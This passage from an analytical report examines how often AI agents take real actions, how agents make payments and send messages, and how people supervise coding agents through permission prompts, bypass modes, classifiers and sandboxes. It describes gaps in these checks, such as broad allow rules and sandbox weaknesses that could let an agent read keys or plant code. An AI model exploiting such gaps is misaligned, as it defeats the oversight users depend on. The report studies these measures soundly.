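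Anthropic's data on Claude suggest that such gaps are realistic. The June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found that work conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. Building one app therefore uses as many tokens as 15 or more explanations, even before comparing a chat product with a dedicated coding agent.

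Heavy users distort the figures further. Among engineers with organisational accounts, Codex accounted for 88.3% of all output tokens, but its share for the average engineer was 26.8%. Among legal staff, the corresponding figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. Such gaps arise when a few people generate most of the tokens. For example, if three engineers use only ChatGPT and generate 10,000 tokens each, while a fourth uses only Codex and generates 230,000, Codex has 88% of the group's tokens, but the average of the four individual shares is 25%. The average is the better guide to how a typical employee works. It has also risen quickly, quintupling among engineers since the start of 2026.

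Even the 99.8% token share for OpenAI's staff doesn't show whether they use Codex instead of ChatGPT or in addition to it. Johnston and colleagues conclude that Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for work at OpenAI, and they may be right. But the median worker's output across the two products grew at least tenfold in every job function between November 2025 and June 2026. If staff asked ChatGPT as many questions as before but gave Codex vastly more work, ChatGPT's share would still shrink to almost nothing. OpenAI is also an unusual employer, with no limits on AI use and an internal campaign to teach people to use Codex.

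The researchers count everything on Codex as agentic and everything on ChatGPT as conversational, which they acknowledge is a simplification, so none of these figures is a share of actions. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool. (A turn is one user request and the work that follows it.) If ChatGPT handled more than 2.75 times as many turns as Codex, most of the turns that used a tool were in the "conversational" product. Johnston and colleagues don't publish the number of turns, but this seems likely because fewer than 1% of individual users were on Codex.

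Counting tool use can overstate how much agents act. A web search in ChatGPT counts as tool use, though it only reads. "Code understanding" is one of the largest categories of work on Codex, and an agent that reads a program and explains it changes nothing. Token counts can also understate action, because a consequential action may need very few tokens. A request that issues a $5,000 refund is about as long as one that issues a $5 refund, and much shorter than a summary of the refund policy.

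The study's data on task size are more informative about how much work people hand over. In December 2025, 2.1% of active individual Codex users made at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6% did. These are shares of users, not of requests, and they come from a 0.1% sample of individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. If individual requests are getting bigger, counting requests will understate the growth in the work agents do.

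Agents' activity can also be measured by running time. OpenAI's staff had a median of 2.5 hours of Codex work running per day and about 71 hours at the 99th percentile, which is possible because one person can run several agents at once. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. An agent may spend those hours reading files or changing them, so running time measures how much activity somebody might need to oversee but not what share of it is action.

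### Delegating a task and taking an action

Anthropic's Economic Index, the longest-running series on how people work with an AI model, divides conversations into automation and augmentation. In automation, the user delegates a task with little further input. This includes direct instructions ("translate this document") and feedback loops, such as asking for an edited email and then for a more casual version. In augmentation, the user and the model work together, which includes refining a task, checking the user's work and learning.

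Delegation has not risen steadily in chats on Claude.ai, even as agents have improved. Anthropic's January 2026 edition reports that joint work rose by five percentage points to 52% of conversations in November 2025, while delegation fell by four points to 45%. Delegation had been slightly ahead in the previous edition, where the figures work out at about 47% for joint work and 49% for delegation. Anthropic suggests that new features such as file creation and persistent memory may have encouraged people to collaborate more with Claude. The trade publication PPC Land reports that joint work was at 53% by February 2026. The latest edition, from June 2026, uses the division mainly to compare survey respondents, and its main text gives no overall split.

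Businesses that use Claude through the API delegate more. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic classed 77% of business API uses as automation, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. The March 2026 edition reported that automation in API traffic had "decreased sharply", but it is unclear whether businesses were delegating less. Anthropic explains that Claude Code had come to make up a large share of the sampled API traffic, and that it splits coding work into many small calls, each labelled separately. A job that a developer delegated in one sentence could therefore appear as a series of smaller exchanges. PPC Land also attributes the fall to how workflows are classified rather than to less delegation.

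According to the March edition, people were also moving coding tasks from joint work on Claude.ai to more automated workflows in the API. This shift increases delegation overall, but the increase doesn't appear in the Claude.ai figures. In the June edition, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. (The chat figure includes Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work.) On a five-point scale of how much Claude decided for itself, Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher, and about two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. Part of the gap remained when both products used the same class of model.

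The split on Claude.ai is therefore weak evidence against a shift towards agents. A move towards delegation is also weak evidence for one, because Claude can complete a delegated task without taking any action beyond writing a reply. A person who asks Claude to translate a contract, for example, delegates the whole task but gets back only text. In the June edition, the main output was an explanation in 17% of chat and Cowork conversations, a document or report in 15%, and guidance in 11%. Among work conversations, 7% produced a draft email, which somebody still had to send unless Claude had a tool for it.

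Joint work can also involve plenty of action. If the lamp shop's clerk and her agent work through a complaint together, settle on a refund, and she has the agent issue it, the Economic Index would probably count this as augmentation, although the agent has moved money. Delegation is a better measure of autonomy than of action, but still an imperfect one, since a user can hand over a task and then check the result line by line.

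### Comparing the measures

The table sets the logs beside the counts of tools from Stein and Cohere.

| Who measured | Unit | Period | Value | What could bias it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | Tool downloads | November 2024 to February 2026, monthly | Actions rose from 27% to 65% | Servers with long tool lists count more; installing is not using |
| Cohere | Published tools | May 2026, snapshot | 2.6% complete a recorded work task | Tests tools singly; omits private servers |
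| Atlassian | Tool calls to its MCP server | Undated snapshot | Nearly a third are writes | One work-tracking system; promotional source |
| Anthropic | Tool calls on its public API | Late 2025 to early 2026, snapshot | 0.8% appear irreversible | Model-made labels; simulations; agents with many calls count more |
| Johnston and colleagues | Output tokens on Codex and ChatGPT | 28 days to 11 June 2026, part of a series | Codex share 99.8% (OpenAI staff), 63.3% (organisations), 16.5% (individuals) | Long tasks and heavy users count more; product stands in for action |
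| Johnston and colleagues | Turns | Week before 11 June 2026, snapshot | 60.3% on Codex and 21.9% on ChatGPT used a tool | Includes tools that only read |
| Anthropic | Claude.ai conversations | August and November 2025, part of a series | Delegation fell from about 49% to 45% | Delegated tasks may yield only text; work moves to other products |

The 65%, the third and the 0.8% can all be true at once. Suppose the lamp shop gives its agent 20 tools, 13 of which can change something. In one week the agent makes 3,000 calls. It uses 2,000 of them to read messages, orders and stock levels, often looking up the same order several times. Another 976 update notes, labels and stock records, which the staff can correct later. The remaining 24 send emails to customers. So 65% of the installed tools can take actions, a third of the calls are actions, and 0.8% of the calls are irreversible.

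The example shows only that the figures are compatible. The real figures describe different groups of agents, so they can't meaningfully be multiplied together or treated as stages of one process. The download share is the relevant figure for what agents are equipped to do. Atlassian's figure is the closest measure of how often they change something, and only Anthropic's comes close to measuring how often a mistake would be permanent.

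Only some of the measures can show a trend. Stein's downloads, the Codex shares and the Economic Index are time series, and the Agentic AI Foundation compares call volumes between January and August. Atlassian's write share and Anthropic's 0.8% are snapshots. So the evidence of change covers which tools people install, which products they use, how they divide the work and how many calls their agents make. None of these companies has published the share of tool calls that are actions, or that are irreversible, for more than one date.

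## Agents that move money and send messages

When people explain why agents need oversight, they most often cite payments and outgoing messages. Both leave a record outside the agent, in a ledger or an inbox. Developers have given agents many more ways to pay since early 2025, but the amount of money that agents demonstrably move is still tiny.

### Servers that can execute payments

Stein counted 47 MCP servers able to execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, a 34-fold rise. Public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period, so the rise in payment servers may just reflect overall growth. Stein's blog post gives just over 1,200 for January 2026, so either roughly 370 payment servers appeared in one month or the two versions of the analysis labelled some servers differently.

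A language model read each server's description and scored its "payments autonomy" from 0 to 4:

| Score | What the server can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing specific to payments | A tool for controlling a desktop computer |
| 1 | Show payment information | A reader for bank balances and past transactions |
| 2 | Create a payment link or request | An invoice link that a customer still has to pay |
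| 3 | Execute payments through a company such as Stripe or PayPal | The lamp shop's refund tool |
| 4 | Execute payments directly | A cryptocurrency wallet that can send funds |

"Autonomy" is a misleading name for this scale, because it mostly ranks payment routes rather than how closely a person supervises them. If a shop approved every cryptocurrency transfer by hand but let its agent issue Stripe refunds unsupervised, the transfers would still score higher. The scale works better as a measure of how few safeguards could stop an agent's mistake from causing a loss. At level 3, for example, a payment company can still decline the transaction.

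The desktop tool scores 0 even though an agent could use it to log in to a bank's website and transfer money. The count therefore covers dedicated payment servers but misses tools that control browsers and whole computers, the group whose downloads have grown most. It is also unclear which scores the 1,578 includes. Stein's text describes servers that can execute payments, which should mean scores of 3 and 4, but the chart's caption refers to "any tools for payments".

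Six people checked the scores and agreed with the model 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42, which is only moderate agreement beyond chance. Most servers have nothing to do with payments, so a score of "0" is usually right. If both figures describe the same comparisons, chance alone would produce about 71% agreement. Payment servers are only 8% of the total, so even a low error rate among the others could inflate their count. If the model wrongly gave a payment score to a hypothetical 2% of the others, it would add about 350 servers.

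Stein reports a trend towards tools that let agents pay directly in cryptocurrency, and the blog post describes a "notable concentration" there, but neither gives the share. Regulators worry about these tools because cryptocurrency transfers get less oversight and are harder to reverse. The monitoring is part of a collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, whose staff worked to make it useful for government forecasting. One fear is an "agent bank run", in which many agents with banking tools withdraw money at once. Stein describes such structural risks as mostly theoretical.

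Counting tools is useful to a regulator mainly because it reveals new products early. A server for Coinbase's cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and an official one followed in April, whereas Stein expects interviews with regulated companies to pick up such products months or years later. But a published payment tool may never move real money, either because nobody installs it or because the developers who do only try it out with test money.

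### Payments that agents have made

Card networks handle the agent payments that look most like ordinary shopping, but they publish very few numbers. In December 2025, Visa reported "hundreds" of agent-started transactions in controlled pilots, according to Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off*. In one, an agent from the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports demonstrated buying headphones through a browser. Mastercard has run pilots in Australia, the United Arab Emirates and Latin America. These pilots show that the technology works, but they are poor evidence of demand.

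Visa also predicted that millions of people would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 Visa had processed 281 billion transactions in a year and had not disclosed how many came from agents. Its chief executive called the business "very small" next to the rest of Visa. Even 100 million agent payments would fit that description, since they would be less than 0.04% of Visa's total. Mastercard's management also said agent transaction volumes were not yet significant but were rising every week, according to *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (The Paypers).

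The closest estimate of agents' market share comes from research that Mastercard cited in July. The research estimated that agents mediate 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value, as Hobart-Williams reports. If these figures are right, the average agent purchase is about half the size of the average online purchase. "Mediate" could also cover sales where an agent found the product and a person paid for it.

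No published estimate of agents' share of all payments seems to exist. The share is probably below 0.4%, because e-commerce is only part of all payments, but agents may also pay bills that don't count as e-commerce. Visa expects automatic invoice payments between businesses to be among the first uses to catch on.

Services that let people buy inside a chat are also hard to measure from outside. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, compares four payment standards for agents, including OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol. The full payment volume is public only for x402, which settles payments in cryptocurrency.

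x402 lets software pay for something as part of an ordinary web request. The software asks for a page or some data, and the seller's server replies with a price. The software repeats its request with a signed payment authorisation attached. A third company, the facilitator, checks the signature, records the transfer on a blockchain and covers the network fee. Typical purchases are small. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, a post from an investor in the industry, gives the example of a company that extracts data from web pages for one cent per query.

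The following estimates all concern payments of this kind:

| Source and method | Period | Value | Transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firm Keyrock, as cited by the security company OpenZeppelin (2026) | May 2025 to April 2026 | $73 million | 176 million |
| Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, minus known tests and fake trades | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | $15.0 million | 109.6 million |
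| Hodge, everything settled through known facilitators | May 2025 to about September 2026 | $52.7 million | 198.9 million |
| Hodge, after screening | Same | $25.6 million | Not given |
| Hodge, apparently from agents | Same | $0.15 to $1.9 million | Not given |

Hodge's screening removed addresses that paid themselves, large flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which together accounted for about half of the value. Faking activity is cheap because the facilitator pays the network fee, so someone can make a service look busy by recirculating the same few dollars. Real transactions also included a lot of speculation. In late 2025, much of the volume was consistent with people creating meme tokens, a kind of joke cryptocurrency.

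Separating agents from ordinary software is harder because a scheduled script and an agent leave identical records, so Hodge used two tests. Under the permissive test, a payer counts as an agent if its payments average under a dollar and vary in size. The strict test also requires activity over several months and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. By these tests, agents account for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the screened value.

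Hodge acknowledges that an agent repeatedly buying the same service at a fixed price would look like a script. The tests also exclude any agent whose purchases average more than a dollar, so they can't find the large mistaken payments that a regulator would care most about. Hodge separately estimates that agents spend $5,000 to $11,000 a month. The strict test gives nearly $10,000 a month, which is within that range, while the permissive test gives about $120,000.

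Headline figures for this market therefore need some care. Bloomberg, using data from x402's own website, reported $24 million in agent payments over 30 days, but according to a16z crypto, blockchain data for the same period showed about $3 million. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but the totals in the study it commissioned from the data company Artemis give an average of about 14 cents. Even if agents had made all 198.9 million x402 payments, they would equal about six hours of Visa's normal traffic.

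### How a delegated payment is limited

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) shows how a person can let an agent pay without giving it unlimited access to an account. It records the user's permission in "mandates", which are signed digital documents that reveal any later tampering. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) contrasts this with x402, which builds the payment into the web request. Suppose the lamp shop's owner wants her agent to order 50 lampshades while she is away. Following the description in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), with invented limits, the purchase goes roughly like this:

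1. **Authorisation.** Before she leaves, the owner authorises the agent through two "open" mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment.
2. **Spending cap.** The mandates set a limit of $600.
3. **Merchant restriction.** They name two wholesalers that the agent may buy from.
4. **Confirmation.** The chosen wholesaler signs the final order. Two "closed" mandates then tie the permission to that exact order, using a code that changes if anyone alters the order. An owner who is present approves both closed mandates herself. An owner who is away relies on the limits she set earlier.
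5. **Liability.** The mandates and receipts are kept as evidence of what she authorised and what the agent bought.
6. **Reversal.** If the lampshades never arrive, she can dispute the charge with her card company.

Card networks are adding their own checks. According to The Paypers, Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a substitute code, verifies that the buyer authorised the agent, and notifies both the merchant and the card issuer of the transaction. A separate Mastercard product records what the buyer intended.

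None of this ensures that the agent chooses well. A misleading product page could lead it to buy the wrong lampshades for $590 from an approved wholesaler, and every mandate would still be valid. The cap limits how much the owner can lose, and the evidence shows what she agreed to. Visa's Oliver Jenkyn, quoted in ITWeb's *Anticipation mounts for agentic commerce* (2026), described the error rate as "very high" when agents try to buy through websites designed for people.

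Evidence of authorisation also doesn't determine who pays for a mistake. Jenkyn named liability for an agent's wrong purchase as an open question, and Visa lists four parties that could be liable: the user, the platform that ran the agent, the company that built the model, and the merchant. Card disputes also depend on there being one clear order to contest. If agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour, there is no settled way to reverse a payment that went wrong.

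Once a cryptocurrency payment settles on a blockchain, no card issuer can reverse it, so the buyer depends on the seller for a refund. Mastercard makes this argument for cards in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Cards Will Power Agentic Commerce*, citing their consumer protections and dispute rights. Mastercard has an interest in that conclusion, but the difference in buyer protection is real. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) proposes a way to make purchases refundable when agents pay in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency such as the dollar.

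x402 also leaves no natural place for confirmation. The agent signs and the facilitator sends the money, so Hodge concludes that a hold or a review queue would have "nowhere to sit". The other limits can survive. The Machine Payments Protocol, built by Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, has "sessions" that set a spending limit in advance, according to the data company Dune. Several card-based protocols are adding stablecoin support, so a buyer could also keep the signed record of what she authorised while losing the right to dispute the charge.

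Being unable to reverse a payment hardly matters for a one-cent query, since nobody would dispute a cent. It matters more if a faulty agent repeats the query a million times and spends $10,000. A bank's alert for unusually large payments would miss this, so a cap on total spending is more useful here than a limit on each payment.

### What consumers say they allow

The consulting firm EY surveyed more than 18,000 people in 23 markets for *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026). Ten percent reported using an agent to buy products for them. Eleven percent let AI refill shopping carts and make purchases automatically, and 11% let it carry out banking tasks without intervention. Overall, 16% had used some form of autonomous AI in the previous six months, so these groups overlap heavily.

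The figures of 10% of people and 0.4% of e-commerce transactions are compatible. If one shopper in ten had used an agent for a single purchase in six months, and shoppers made an average of 25 online purchases in that time (an invented number), agents would account for 0.4% of purchases. EY's figure is harder to reconcile with the view of Visa's chief executive that few consumers are buying through agents yet. Some respondents were probably thinking of older services, such as a grocery subscription that reorders automatically. EY also advises companies on adopting AI, so it benefits if they believe their customers are already using agents.

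EY's respondents seemed more cautious when asked what they preferred. Given a choice between an autonomous AI, an AI assistant and no AI, 36% preferred the autonomous version for redeeming discounts, 19% for buying household items and 14% for investment decisions.

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 2,000 American adults online for Visa in January and February 2026, and Chain Store Age reported the results in *Visa*. Six in ten would not let AI spend any amount without their approval. Only 38% were comfortable with AI completing a purchase, while 58% were comfortable with it comparing prices. Visa stands to earn fees from agent purchases, so it had little reason to exaggerate people's reluctance. It had more reason to publicise the finding that people trust agents more when a bank (36%) or payment network (35%) backs them than when they are independent (28%).

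The same survey found that 27% were comfortable with AI spending money without limits. If these people are all among the four in ten who would allow some spending without approval, only about 13% would want a spending cap but no approval step, which is roughly what AP2 provides when the user is away. This estimate is rough because it compares what people would allow with what they feel comfortable with. Still, most respondents seem to want the version of AP2 in which they are present and approve the final order.

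### Sending messages

There is much less data on messages. Resend, an email service for software developers, received more than a million MCP tool calls in one month in summer 2026, after its monthly total doubled between July and August, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The number of emails sent could be lower or higher, because some calls may have only checked whether a message arrived, while a single call could send a newsletter to thousands of people. The Foundation doesn't separate sending from drafting, and no other 2026 figure seems to do so either.

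The lamp shop can't take back an email because its mail system passes a copy to the customer's email provider, which the shop doesn't control. A recall function may work within one company, where the same administrator runs both mailboxes, but a shop generally can't delete an email from a customer's account. A second email can correct a wrong price, but it can't undo the disclosure of someone else's home address.

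The simplest protection is to let the agent write drafts but not send them. The shop can give it an account without permission to send, or connect it to a server that has a "create draft" tool and no "send" tool. The second method doesn't stop an agent that also controls a browser logged in to the mailbox, because it can open the draft and click "send". Draft-only access also requires the clerk to read and send every message.

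Delayed sending keeps the process automatic but leaves time to step in. The "undo send" button in email programs works by holding each message for a few seconds. A shop could hold its agent's messages for ten minutes. The delay is most useful against bulk mistakes. If the agent normally writes 20 emails an hour and suddenly queues 2,000, a simple counter can freeze the queue before any of them go out. The delay does much less to stop one bad email among the usual 20 unless somebody reads them, and it also holds up urgent replies.

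The shop can also restrict who receives the agent's messages, much as a mandate restricts merchants. For example, it might let the agent reply only to the address a complaint came from. An attacker could then no longer make the agent send customer records to a third party. But if the attacker wrote the complaint, the reply goes to the attacker, so the shop would also need to limit which records the agent can read.

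## Records of how people supervise agents

Most published records of how people supervise agents come from Anthropic, and most of those describe one product, Claude Code. OpenAI has released a few figures for Codex, and researchers have asked developers about their habits, but no comparable records seem to exist for agents that issue refunds or send email. Anthropic also points out that agents' work on software is unusually easy to supervise, because a developer can test the result before releasing it.

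Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. The user could approve or refuse each request, tell Claude Code to stop asking, or interrupt it while it worked.

### Auto-approval and interruptions

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approve about 20% of the time, which let the agent work without asking about any action. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more. People with about ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for experienced users. (A turn here lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.)

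Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt the agent, because they can refuse a bad step when asked to approve it. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but the published figures don't show that the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. Anthropic gives both rates by experience, not by approval setting. Suppose experienced users interrupt 3% of turns when auto-approve is on and 13% when it is off. If 40% of their turns are auto-approved, the average is 9%, as in Anthropic's data, even though they rarely step in when the agent is running freely. (The 3% and 13% are invented.)

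Longer turns could also produce the rise. A user has more time to interrupt a ten-minute turn than a one-minute turn. If experienced users' turns lasted 1.8 times as long on average, they could interrupt 9% of turns instead of 5% without interrupting more often per minute of work. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

It is also unclear whether individual users change their habits. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study in mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

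### How long agents run between stops

The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch in full. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the months before the study, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable.

The growth came in the longest turns. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length exceeded by one turn in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that a rapid influx of users changed the mix of sessions, and that people went back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If the second explanation is right, holiday projects may also account for part of the rise, since the peak came just after the holidays.

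Anthropic also studied its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged which tasks were hardest and whether they succeeded.

Interventions per session fell among Anthropic's staff, while among users generally, the more experienced interrupted a larger share of turns. These results don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate as active monitoring and the fall in interventions as a sign that the agent needs less help. Both interpretations may be right. But if either a rise or a fall can indicate good supervision, the number of interventions alone can't show whether people are supervising well.

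### Human involvement in API calls

Anthropic sampled about a million API tool calls from agents that other companies build on Claude. It found that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls.

Claude made these judgements and also assigned the risk scores. When Anthropic checked a number of labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that screens customers' messages for abuse receives text written by people who aren't directing it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. If, hypothetically, Claude were wrong about one in ten of the calls it labelled as involving a person, the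 true share would be 66%.

The labels also don't capture any checks that customers make later. If a clerk checked every one of the lamp shop's refunds each evening before releasing it from a queue, each call might still look as if nobody was involved. So 73% is an upper bound only on the involvement visible to Claude, and the true share of calls that a person checks could be higher or lower. A person who was "involved in some way" also may not have been able to stop the call.

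People were less involved in complex work. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant agents more independence.

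The gap is a concern because mistakes in complex work are often harder to spot. But a task's complexity doesn't determine how much harm a mistake can do. An agent can write a compiler in a test environment without endangering anybody, while a one-line edit to the lamp shop's payment settings could send every refund to the wrong account. The rate of human involvement in the 0.8% of calls that appeared irreversible would be a better test of the coverage claim, but the study's main text doesn't include it.

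### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The figure rose to 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). People may have become less careful, but newer models may also have made fewer objectionable requests, and the two posts may draw on different users.

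Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many people click through by reflex. The rate alone can't show whether people are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an optional Codex mode in which a second AI agent decides on requests that would otherwise go to the user. That reviewer examines every request it receives and isn't subject to boredom, yet it still approves around 99% of them. The two products require approval for different things, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

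Claude Code users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent asks them to approve. This shows that many users read what they are asked to approve when the question is what the agent should do, but not that they would notice a dangerous command. The shop's owner can find plenty to disagree with in a plan for rebuilding the checkout page, and sending it back takes her little effort. Once she has accepted the plan, she has some reason to accept the 30 commands that carry it out.

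Many developers seem to prefer this kind of check. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting how much freedom coding agents have, surveyed 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two others wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. The sample is tiny, but the preference is consistent with the 39%.

Users' settings are stronger evidence than the approval rate that prompts have stopped working as a check, because a person who has switched off a prompt can't be reading it. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in "bypass permissions" mode, which skips almost all checks. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. (Shell commands are typed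 instructions to the computer, such as one to delete a folder.)

Most of these rules are far broader than they look. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts a general interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so an agent allowed to run Python can do almost anything the user can. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active command-line users, as their sum suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent this much freedom.

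OpenAI has seen the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had pre-approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off.

Some of this quarter of sessions may still have a guardrail. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypass mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where the agent can't reach the user's other files. A developer who follows this advice replaces approval with isolation, but one who uses bypass mode on an ordinary laptop removes the main check without replacing it. The published figures don't separate the two cases.

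A standing permission can also outlast the reasons for granting it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that how closely people scrutinize an agent depends on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may be approving out of fatigue. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" while hurrying to fix a broken website may not want the same rule a month later.

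### The change of default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, an automated classifier reviews actions before they run, instead of the user. People who had chosen another default could keep it. Auto mode stayed optional for Enterprise customers and for people using Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider such as Amazon. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans.

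By early December, current versions of Claude Code started in auto mode by default, both in the terminal and in VS Code, a widely used code editor. In earlier versions, auto mode was the default only on certain plans.

Codex relies more on a sandbox. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes default settings that let Codex edit files in the user's project without asking and read most files on the computer, but block network access. Codex has to ask before going beyond the sandbox, and according to OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, these requests go to the user unless she chooses Auto-review.

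| Setting | What runs without case-by-case review | Who reviews the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual (default until August 2026) | Mainly reading files in the project | The user |
| Claude Code, auto (current default) | Reading files and editing those in the project | A classifier |
| Claude Code, bypass permissions | Almost everything | Nobody, with a few exceptions |
| Codex, default | Reading files, editing those in the project and running local commands inside the sandbox | The user |
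| Codex, Auto-review | The same as in the default | A second AI agent |
| Codex, full access | Everything | Nobody |

OpenAI acknowledges that the Codex sandbox has gaps. Codex may still be able to read files containing passwords or access keys, although the network block prevents it from uploading them directly. It could also insert malicious code into a program installed in the project folder, and the user's editor might later run that program outside the sandbox.

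In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, automated review leaves far fewer decisions to the user. Of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, 9,280 stay within the sandbox and 720 need review. Under manual approval, a person would have to answer all 720 requests. With Auto-review, a second agent approves 713 and denies seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and asks the user about the other three. OpenAI calls these figures illustrative and notes that the proportions depend on the task and the sandbox.

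In this example, the share of actions that a person reviews falls from 7.2% to 0.03%, while the share that either a person or an AI reviews stays at 7.2%. So coverage has fallen only if AI review doesn't count. The automated reviewer is already common within OpenAI, where by April 2026 Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens used in the Codex desktop app. Like OpenAI's other token figures, this one could reflect a few long jobs more than a typical person's choice.

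For many Claude Code users, auto mode should increase the number of actions that get some check. It sets aside rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, so the classifier checks commands that previously ran with no review. People who switch from bypass mode also gain a check. A developer who used to read every prompt carefully loses that review unless she switches back to manual approval. The overall effect on protection depends on how many users were reading the prompts carefully.

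The change also makes usage data from before and after August hard to compare. Before August, users who let Claude Code work without asking had usually chosen to do so, whereas a new user may now be in auto mode without having chosen it. A rise in sessions without permission prompts after August would therefore be poor evidence that people trusted the agent more.

### Active monitoring or a formality?

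The records support two explanations for why experienced users stop approving each step an agent takes. On the monitoring account, they have a better method, which is to watch the agent and interrupt when it matters. On the formality account, people were already approving steps without thinking, and switching approval off only makes this visible.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have reported both.

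The 64% is higher than the share for any of the seven types of action. The highest of those was 36%, for using the internet or connected tools, and the share for reading passwords and other sensitive files was 21%. Respondents reported on their own habits, and the researchers didn't aim for a representative sample. The survey doesn't rely on Anthropic's records, but most respondents used its product, Claude Code. It ran in August and September, when many of these users were moving to auto mode.

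Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. If people were replacing approval with other checks, those who gave more autonomy should have used more of them. The finding counts against a strong version of the monitoring account, although these developers may still have watched their agents more closely.

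People seem to interrupt agents mainly to get the work right, and only sometimes as a safety check. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users had received enough help to carry on alone (7%) or wanted to take the next step themselves (7%). Preventing damage wasn't among the common reasons listed, though some corrections may have prevented it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

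Agents also become harder to watch as people run more of them. A developer can follow one agent through a 45-second turn, but not the 71 hours of Codex work a day that Johnston and colleagues found at the 99th percentile of OpenAI's staff.

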